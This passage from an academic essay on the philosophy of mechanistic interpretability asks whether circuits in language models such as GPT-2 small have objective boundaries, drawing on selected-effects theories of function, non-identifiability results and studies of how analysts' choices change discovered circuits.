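In a 2015 paper, Bechtel uses a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion. Kaiser reports that, for Bechtel, "mechanisms as bounded entities don't exist", and scientists impose both the boundaries and the time scale on which they describe what happens inside them. Bechtel relies on work by the neurobiologist Marom, who argues that many biological phenomena are scale-free in time, meaning they have no typical duration. Bechtel therefore considers a mechanism with definite limits to be literally a fiction, but a useful one, because scientists can't explain anything without simplifying.

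The effects of a network's components could be scale-free too. Suppose that the number of edges whose effect on a behaviour exceeds $s$ is

$$N(s) = C s^{-\alpha},$$

with $C$ and $\alpha$ constant. Doubling the threshold then always leaves the same fraction of the edges, $2^{-\alpha}$, whatever the threshold was to begin with. If $\alpha = 1$, it halves the circuit every time. No threshold is special, and researchers who want a small circuit have to impose one.

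Whether this is true has to be tested for each behaviour, since a large gap in the ranking of the edges would rule out a formula like this one. Even without a gap, the ranking would be a fact about the network. Bechtel's argument therefore supports perspectivalism only about the cutoff, and only in systems that have no natural scale. It doesn't support perspectivalism about which components have more effect than others.

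### Functions that come from selection

Dewhurst and Isaac suggest how realists could respond. Suppose natural selection favoured synapses because they pass on signals, and did not favour ephaptic coupling. Then passing on signals is a function that neurons have whether or not anyone is interested in it, and the hierarchy associated with this function is the real one. Garson's functional sense of mechanism gives selected functions a similar role. On this view, only functions have mechanisms, so disease can cause paralysis by disrupting the mechanism for muscle contraction, but there is no mechanism for paralysis itself.

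A restriction like this would exclude some of the odder phenomena that people can specify, such as adding numbers or naming objects in boxes, but also some that researchers care about. If GPT-2 small's errors on IOI sentences are malfunctions, they have no mechanism in the functional sense, and the additional heads that Zhang and colleagues found would be evidence about how a mechanism fails. Garson does not insist that scientists always use "mechanism" in this sense.

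But evolution did not produce GPT-2 small, so the realist needs a broader notion of selection. Garson offers one in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016). On the traditional theory, a trait has the function of doing whatever made earlier copies of it reproduce better than the alternatives. For example, zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies if that is why striped zebras left more offspring. Garson argues that something can also acquire a function without being copied, by doing what causes it to *persist* longer than its rivals in a population.

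The main example is competition between synapses. If a kitten cannot see out of one eye from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Kittens blinded in both eyes keep neurons that can respond to either, so the active synapses must be driving out the inactive ones, which would not be lost through disuse alone. A surviving synapse therefore has the function of carrying visual information, because it survived by doing so. By contrast, Garson thinks that Hebb's rule, by which connections between neurons strengthen when one frequently activates the other, creates no new functions by itself, because it changes connections without any competition between them.

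Critics objected that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks hardness has a function. Garson's later version of the theory therefore requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Rocks may grind each other down, but they do not use up anything other rocks need. The definition makes functions independent of anyone's current interests. It leaves some vagueness about how closely connected a population must be, which Garson compares to vagueness about who is bald.

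### What gradient descent selects

Several writers have compared training to selection. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) describes each gradient step as evaluating features and reinforcing the useful ones. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that such a history, especially training on human feedback, can help give a model's internal states their meaning.

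Gradient descent computes the loss $L$ from the network's output and then changes every weight $w_i$ by a small step,

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nothing ever scores a head separately. This may seem to show that only the whole network has a function, but the same objection would count against stripes, because a zebra also lives or dies as a whole. What matters is whether the process retains a part because of what the part does. In this respect gradient descent is more discriminating than natural selection, since it calculates for each weight how a small change would affect the loss.

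A more serious problem is that training usually involves no rivals. Striped and stripeless zebras both existed, and one kind did better, whereas training normally changes a single network. The derivative describes a slightly different network that nobody builds. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small are present at both the start and the end of training. If training merely strengthens each useful connection, it resembles Hebb's rule, which on Garson's theory creates no functions.

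Heads can compete in a different way, however. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, study a small attention model with three heads, each of which has equal access to every input feature. They prove that gradient descent from small random weights can concentrate a feature in a particular head. In their model, a head has four weights for each feature, and the network multiplies the feature by

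$$\sum_{h=1}^{3} o_h v_h \tanh(q_h k_h),$$

where $q_h$ and $k_h$ control what head $h$ attends to and $v_h$ and $o_h$ control what it writes. While the weights are small, each head's term is roughly the product of its four weights. The push on each weight is then proportional to the product of the head's other three weights and to the error that remains. If the weights in one head start out twice as large as those in another, they get eight times the push. That head grows faster, removes most of the error, and leaves little to make the others grow.

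This fits Garson's definition well. The heads are of the same type, and the common resource is the remaining error. But the losing heads do not disappear, so training retains or fails to retain a head's contribution rather than the head itself. Garson allows something similar for trial-and-error learning, in which an animal keeps some dispositions to behave and loses others.

The same model shows how a selected function can differ from a causal role. Nguyen and colleagues train it equally on two tasks that disagree about one feature. Task A requires the network to ignore the feature, and task B requires it to multiply the feature by $a$. Training settles on the compromise $a/2$. Suppose a single head supplies this and does nothing else:

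| | Squared error on task A | Squared error on task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | $a^2/4$ | $a^2/4$ | $a^2/4$ |
| Without the head | $0$ | $a^2$ | $a^2/2$ |

Someone explaining task A will regard the head as an obstacle, while someone explaining task B will regard it as a working part. But the head became what it is because it lowered the average error, whichever task anyone wants to explain. The people who chose the tasks did influence its function, much as breeders influence the traits of dogs, but that influence is part of the head's history and does not change with a later explainer's interests.

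Language models also contain heads that harm particular tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing at most three heads from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, raised its accuracy on arithmetic questions from 70.4% to 83.5%. They do not claim that competition between tasks explains this. We also cannot infer from a three-head model with simplified weights that the heads of GPT-2 small competed for its name-moving role.

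Even where training does select, it can be unclear what it selects for. A frog snaps at flies, which are small, dark and moving. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) uses a frog's brain activity as an example of representing flies, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein say the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things that the animals' ancestors met were edible flies, the history of selection hardly distinguishes the two descriptions. Likewise, if a name mover head attended to names in most of the training text that shaped it, its function may be to copy names or to copy whatever it attends to.

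The heads of Pythia 1B already attended strongly to the previous token at a point in training when ablating them did no harm, so researchers can't assume that training favoured a recognisable pattern because it was useful. Ablation can't settle whether the pattern was useful either, because it removes a head's whole contribution, while gradient descent responds to small changes in a weight. Increasing a head's contribution slightly may help even if removing it entirely would also help.

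*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes basing functions on use instead of history. A system has the function for which people design, deploy or use it, and a component has the function of doing whatever it does to contribute to the system's function, even if nobody knows about it. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because it contains minerals that form fracture-resistant structures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but on this view the minerals had the function of forming them. The view allows for malfunction, and it suits researchers who want to know why a model does well or badly at what people now use it for. These functions depend on the model's users but not on the researcher explaining it. A head could gain or lose a function when a company finds a new use for the same weights, so a realist who wants boundaries to depend only on the network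 and its history will prefer Garson's theory.

A selected function, however, does not by itself set the boundary of the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small learned to predict text in general, with no separate training on indirect objects. The total change in a weight is a sum over all the training text, and sentences with repeated names contribute a little of it. Training can adjust every weight at every step, so those sentences probably affected almost every head to some degree. In principle, someone could add up their contribution to each head and rank the heads by it. The ranking would be a fact about how GPT-2 small came to be, but to get a circuit from it, someone would still have to decide which sentences count as IOI and how far down the ranking to go.

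## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Even after researchers have settled which sentences count as IOI, how to ablate the rest of the network and how faithful a circuit has to be, more than one circuit may pass. Chen and colleagues, for example, found two barely overlapping subgraphs of GPT-2 small that both perform IOI perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, determine it uniquely. Explanations are non-identifiable when two or more incompatible ones pass the accepted tests.

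### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

A candidate circuit is any subset of the two nodes, and researchers test it by setting the nodes outside it to 0. If they keep only $A$, the output is $X \lor 0 = X$, and if they keep only $B$, it is $0 \lor X = X$. Keeping both leaves the network unchanged. So {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when $X$ is 1.

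A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but gives no reason to choose between {A} and {B}. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the nodes alike must give both circuits the same score, whether it measures size, simplicity or anything else.

Researchers can tell the candidates apart by asking more demanding questions. Suppose they also force one node to 1 while the input is 0, and ask whether the circuit gives the same output as the network. The network outputs 1 whichever node they force, but circuit {B} outputs 0 when they force $A$, because $A$ isn't part of it.

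| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **{A}** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **{B}** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **{A, B}** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Empty circuit** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. If a fraction $q$ of the test questions force $B$ to 1, and $X$ is 0 with probability $1-p$, then {A} has an average error of at least $q(1-p)$. Adding questions can only shrink the set of circuits that answer all of them correctly.

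The winning circuit, however, is the whole network, and under a test this strict, a transformer's circuit would probably include almost all of the model too. Researchers who want a small circuit therefore have to limit the questions they ask or accept less accuracy. They may also not know which questions to ask. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding interventions that separate redundant pathways in large networks is an open problem.

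According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge into each AND gate but only one edge, which can be any of them, into each OR gate. These choices multiply, so a network with ten separate two-input OR gates would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest faithful circuits. The smallest *complete* circuit contains every edge into each OR gate and any one edge into each AND gate, which are the edges someone would have to cut to stop the gates from firing. So replacing faithfulness with completeness removes the ambiguity about OR gates but creates one about AND gates.

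### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for non-identifiability in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched this network in two ways.

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues ran every subnetwork with everything else removed and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

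The second search began with algorithms. XOR can be computed as "$A$ or $B$, and not both", or with other formulas that have different intermediate steps. The researchers took two such formulas and looked for neurons that could carry out each step. To test a match, they copied the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output matched the formula's prediction. After excluding matches already covered by a broader one, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

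The researchers repeated both searches on many networks trained to compute various two-input gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits.

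Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

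Some of this multiplicity comes from the vocabulary of logic gates. In another XOR network, the researchers list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. One first-layer neuron counts as a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) if the threshold between "off" and "on" is −0.003, and as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) if it is 0.321. The neuron's activation must therefore be high when neither input is 1, intermediate when one is, and low when both are. A description with only two values has to group the middle case with one of the others, and either grouping passes the test. Using three values would make this choice unnecessary. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, interpretations depend on a level of abstraction, so changing the level gives a different interpretation of the same circuit.

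Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations can be incompatible in this sense without contradicting each other. For example, 85 subnetworks can each compute XOR on their own. A contradiction arises only if someone claims that more than one of them is *the* mechanism by which the full network computes XOR.

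### Groups of neurons in language models

Researchers cannot search a language model exhaustively, but they can search a small group of its neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are needed and whether other neurons could do the same job.

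Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on the questions they could answer. For each question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?") and patched activations from that run into the run on the full question. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for which this strongly reduced the right answer's lead over the intermediate one, then measured the effect of patching each of their $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets. In the *Lion King* example, a subset flips the answer if patching it makes the model give "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar".

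| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions tested** | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| **All 12 neurons flip the answer** | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| **Size of the smallest subset that flips it** | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| **Two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it** | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Groups of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. The full group flipped the answer in 28 cases. In 15 of these, the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, and in 13 of those 15, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. In the other 13 cases, where the lead was larger, this was possible in only 4. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

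Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. The real neurons differ in strength and their effects don't add up perfectly, but a scaled additive model fits them fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90). So a subset can look unique just because the answer is hard to flip, even if the neurons work in the same way as those behind less confident answers.

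These subsets are not circuits in Wang and colleagues' sense, because Yavuz tested which neurons can overturn an answer, whereas a circuit is supposed to produce one. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so even if just one subset of them overturns an answer, others elsewhere in the model may do so too. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead substantially, so part of the effect is general disruption.

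Yavuz also found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that resemble node $c$ in the toy network. Zeroing them cut the model's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly vary between questions. This group also contained many interchangeable subsets by the zero-ablation standard, although Yavuz found no sign that any of its neurons carried information about a particular city.

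### Are the tests too weak?

Such results have three possible interpretations. The tests may be too weak to find the one correct circuit. The network may contain redundant circuits, in which case the mechanism is the full set of them. Or there may be no fact about which circuit is the mechanism.

The XOR results suggest that weak tests are at least part of the reason several circuits can explain the same behaviour. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a subnetwork can pass the circuit test by getting four yes-or-no answers right. IOI has many more sentences, but the usual measure of accuracy depends only on which of two names scores higher.

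Chen and colleagues found a tiny circuit that shows how little this may require. It has three edges in a single path from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 in layer 10 and on to the output. With every other edge set to zero, it still chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. Since the circuit cuts off the head's queries and keys, the head can't distinguish positions and should attend to all of them equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If this explanation is right, the circuit passes a test of accuracy mostly by counting names rather than by doing what GPT-2 small does, and it uses a head that works against the right answer in the full network.

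Stricter tests allow fewer such shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues ran one search method repeatedly and required only that the circuits produce the right name, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When they required the circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the figure rose to 34%.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used a test like those in Méloux and colleagues' second search. They took pairs of IOI prompts with different right answers, ran the model on one prompt, and replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with those from a run on the other. A set of heads passes if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of the pairs. In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair of heads passes, and three are needed. The researchers also tested five models that share GPT-2 small's architecture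 and differ from one another only in the random seed used in training. In each, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passes.

This is good evidence that a demanding test can single out one smallest set of heads in a real language model. But it covers only the heads that deliver the answer at the last word, and it doesn't rule out larger sets that also pass. The size of the smallest set also depends on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models need three heads.

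Sampling error can also add false candidates. He et al. simulated the common practice of scoring every candidate on the same batch of prompts and accepting any that clears the threshold. When the best candidate's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure still accepted at least one candidate 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

But weak tests don't account for every case in which several circuits fit. The 159 matches in the XOR network all passed a perfect version of the copying test, so this kind of test doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Without such evidence, the realist can still believe that there is a true algorithm. Similarly, a witness who remembers only half of a number plate may not know which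 of two cars was at the scene, even though only one of them was there.

### Is the mechanism the larger set?

In the A-or-B network, both nodes carry the input to the output on every run, and either would be enough alone, so there is no single correct path to find. Philosophers call this overdetermination. As with the two kidneys, removing just one has no visible effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, so methods based on ablation probably miss many real causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that a component may have played a part even if ablating it has no effect. But it argues that there is no barrier in principle to identifying the causes, since researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like, with a different change each time.

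To show redundancy, researchers must find that the behaviour survives the removal of any one of the suspected paths but not the removal of all of them. The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small come close to this pattern, although the backups take over only once the name movers are gone. Makou and colleagues cite a clearer case from Llama-2 7B, in which several pathways write the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text.

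Chen and colleagues think their IOI circuits are redundant in this stronger sense, with several active whenever the model runs normally. The ablations don't fit this very well. Removing the first of their two circuits reduces the model's accuracy to 46.2%, about what it would get by guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. Removing the second reduces it to 45.8%. If the circuits were independent alternatives, like {A} and {B}, the model should have stayed accurate after losing either one.

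Different circuits can explain the same behaviour, probably because they depend on some of the same edges. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times with a penalty for reusing edges. The 20 circuits averaged more than 900 edges each and had only 11 in common, but those 11 edges alone achieve more than 90% accuracy. Most of the edges in each circuit seem to add little, so the low overlap exaggerates how different the circuits are.

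The three-edge circuit comes from this common core. In the intact model, removing any one of its edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cuts it to about 31%. The edges look redundant individually, but 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so removing two must push the model towards the wrong name. Chen and colleagues add that even the whole core is dispensable in one sense. When they treat the two orders of the names as separate tasks, their search finds good circuits for each that use none of the three edges.

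Makou and colleagues have better evidence that circuits can differ in structure without differing in function. Their circuits for copying rare and common tokens were largely interchangeable, and even repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency found different edges that did the same job. They compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. Mahale, by contrast, reports that circuits found with different analytic settings are not interchangeable. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

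A realist can accept redundancy, because a mechanism with two sufficient paths still has a boundary that contains both. But if every circuit that passes belongs to the mechanism, the mechanism may be very large. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits together contain 7,382 edges, almost a quarter of those in GPT-2 small, and further runs would probably add more. Many of these edges may be irrelevant ones that the search failed to remove. Researchers need the first reading's stricter tests to distinguish them from real alternatives.

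### Is there no fact about which circuit it is?

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations of language models are inherently non-canonical, which is closest to the third reading. They support this with a theorem that assumes the contributions of edges add up, and that two sets of edges that overlap little have almost the same total on every prompt. If the model's answers also score above the alternatives by a wide enough margin, both sets give the same answers as the full model.

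The theorem assumes that such sets exist, and we can expect them because there are so many candidates. Suppose 30 edges each add between 0 and 1 to a logit difference. They have more than a billion subsets, but the totals all lie between 0 and 30, so a test accurate to 0.001 can distinguish only about 30,000 of them, and many subsets must tie. Two prompts allow about 900 million pairs of totals, which is still fewer than the number of subsets, so some must tie on both. Three prompts allow 27 trillion combinations, so the subsets could all differ. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the same calculation shows that some subsets must tie on up to about 1,300 prompts. With more prompts, subsets may still tie, but counting alone doesn't guarantee it. The argument is therefore that any limited test cannot distinguish between many circuits, which supports the first reading at least as well as the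 third.

Two explanations that no possible intervention could separate would be better evidence for the third reading. Méloux and colleagues compare such a pair to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. A realist could say that only one explanation is true, although nobody can find out which, or that both describe the same facts in different notation. The second answer is more attractive for neural networks, because researchers can read every weight and activation. They can know everything the network does and disagree only about how to summarise it.

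Perspectivalism doesn't follow even if there is no fact about which circuit is the mechanism. In the A-or-B network, the two nodes do exactly the same thing, so neither the facts nor anyone's interests make {A} rather than {B} the mechanism. A researcher could only choose between them arbitrarily.

The choice between {A} and {A, B} can depend on a researcher's interests. Someone who wants the shortest sufficient account will stop at one node, while someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both. A realist will reply, as with node $c$, that these are different questions and that facts about the network answer both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position that both sides can accept, which is that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that finding the best one is an "objective inference problem" once researchers have fixed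 the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error. If several explanations are equally good, that too is a fact about the network and the task, and researchers should report the whole set.

Non-uniqueness supports perspectivalism only if it survives every relevant test and the remaining candidates differ in ways that matter to explainers. The neuron that passes for either NAND or NOR comes closer to meeting these conditions than {A} and {B} do. An explainer who wants to know when both inputs are on has a reason to choose the threshold that makes the neuron NAND, and one who wants to know when both are off has a reason to choose the threshold that makes it NOR. But both are describing the same three levels of activation, which don't depend on the choice of threshold.

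## How an analyst's choices change the circuit that is found

Several circuits can pass the same test, and researchers also differ over which test to run, which prompts to use and how to search for edges. A full set of these choices is a specification, and two specifications can yield different circuits for the same behaviour of the same network. Boundary realists have to explain the difference if the circuits are answers to the same question, but not if they are answers to different questions.

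Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a single circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how it is tested. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit. They used mean ablation, ablated whole heads rather than single edges, treated each position in the sentence separately, and averaged the logit differences before calculating the percentage. When Miller and colleagues varied these settings, ablating edges raised the score, while resampling or ablating at every position at once generally lowered it. Some settings gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages also gave a much higher figure.

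A few individual prompts had faithfulness scores of tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, explain how such extremes can arise. Faithfulness is the circuit's response to a change of prompt divided by the model's response. If the change shifts the model's preference by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.40, the circuit is off by 20%. If the shifts are 0.01 and −0.09, the gap is still 0.10, but the circuit is off by 1,000%. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of this variation between prompts is harmless, because it comes from how researchers define the score.

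The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the algorithm in advance. One of these transformers calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its attention heads uses an edge from the input only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so the edge, like node $c$ in the toy network, looks essential under zero ablation and dispensable under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the correct circuit but searched for the circuit with resampling, so their algorithms appeared to miss these edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested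 found it perfectly.

### Seven choices on one task

In August 2026, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would describe a model to a regulator in the same way. Mahale varied seven analysis choices in combination, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Every option came from published code, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

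| Choice | What it settles | Options | Pairs that still disagree if all analysts make the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metric** | How to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| **Ablation** | What replaces the excluded edges' values | 7 | 70.1% |
| **Discovery objective** | What guides the search for edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| **Threshold** | How high a circuit must score, which sets its size | 3 | 70.7% |
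| **Contrast prompts** | Where borrowed values come from | 4 | 70.9% |
| **Prompt variant** | How the IOI sentences are worded | 2 | 72.3% |
| **Seed** | Which prompts the analyst happens to sample | 5 | 73.1% |

A seventh discovery objective crashed on the software's own standard task. Two of the ablations never use contrast prompts, so there are $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations of ablation and contrast, and the total number of specifications is

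$$6 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 15{,}840.$$

In 8,279 of these specifications (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 usable. A circuit almost always met the threshold under comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit. Under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone, none did in 78% of cases. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the usable specifications, although it made up only 25% of those in the design.

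The median pair of circuits shares 4% of its edges, and only 1% of pairs share more than 80%. The mean overlap is 14%, about 45 times what Mahale would expect from random circuits with 200 edges, the median size.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers do most of the work and how many components take part. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the probability that two specifications lead to different statements is

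$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Mahale found that $F$ was 73.2%. 41.1% of specifications led to the most common statement, which describes a widely distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. Another 28.5% led to the second most common, which describes a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers.

Mahale says that these two statements contradict each other. They do if both are meant to say where most of the computation happens. But the IOI mechanism that Wang and colleagues described runs from early heads that detect a repeated name to late heads that copy the other name into the output. A small circuit might keep only the last steps, and a large one might include much of the early processing. Both circuits could then be parts of one mechanism.

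Mahale proposes a criterion for whether anyone should file such a statement as evidence. The analyst lists every defensible specification and finds the share $\pi^*$ that lead to the most common statement. The evidence is good enough to file at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The loosest tolerance Mahale considered requires 80% of specifications to agree, but only 41.1% do. The criterion is useful because nobody has to decide which specification is right, but a false statement can pass if all the specifications share the same flaw.

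Circuit size causes much of the disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the proportion of pairs that disagreed fell to 27.1%. That average includes circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same statement. Among smaller circuits, Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagreed.

With size held fixed, discovered circuits disagree in 27.5% of pairs and random ones in 42.3%, so the search does better than chance. (The first figure differs slightly from 27.1% because these statements still mention size.) This advantage comes from small circuits, however. At 1,000 edges, discovered circuits disagree in 51% of pairs and random ones never do, because a thousand random edges touch every head and MLP block and so always produce the same statement. Perfect agreement can therefore occur between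 statements that give no information about the behaviour.

These results cover one small model and one task. Mahale plans to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160M and does not predict whether larger models will show more or less disagreement.

### Different edges, same performance

Two months earlier, Makou and colleagues had reached a more reassuring conclusion. In their main task, which was copying, a model reads five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a fifth condition that mixed them. They drew three samples for each condition and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave $5 \times 5 \times 3 = 75$ circuits.

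In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average and circuits from the same band by 38.5%, so most of the variation appears even when only the sample of words changes. Of the edges found in just one condition, only about 1% appeared in all three searches for that condition.

To test whether such edges do anything special, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found only in condition $b$. They compared the gain in accuracy on $b$, written $\Delta_b$, with the average gain on the other four conditions:

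$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\Delta_b}.$$

A value near 1 means that the added edges help everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they are specialised. The value was 0.81 in the smallest model and between 0.93 and 0.97 in the others. Edges found only with rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

The shared core consists of the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, and it recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. The edges common to all five conditions recover much less, only 14% in the largest model.

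These results are informative only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. Six learned both rules and relied on attention heads for copying and on MLPs for memory. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency was −0.06). This shows that the method can detect two mechanisms in a small network trained to have them, but not that it would do so in a large network that developed them without such training.

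Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates how well the selected edges perform. Many researchers select particular edges but then test the circuit at what Makou and colleagues call source level, keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected edge. The measured accuracy can therefore depend on connections outside the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. The edges common to all conditions achieved an accuracy of 51–99% at source level but only 12–62% at edge level, and in the largest model the difference was 85 percentage points.

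A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are", gave similar transfer efficiencies of 0.94–0.99.

### Do the two studies conflict?

For Makou and colleagues, circuits with different edges can do the same work. Mahale argues that the IOI circuits do not. Both studies checked how often two circuits get the same examples right. Mahale found agreement on 60% of examples and then calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

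$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's kappa was 0.015.

Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78–93% in their four larger models, but this is roughly what circuits this accurate would reach if their errors were unrelated, because both would usually be right. The circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 79\%$ of examples, and at 96% accuracy they agree on 92%. Kappa would therefore probably be low here too, and the two studies may hardly differ on the one measure that both used.

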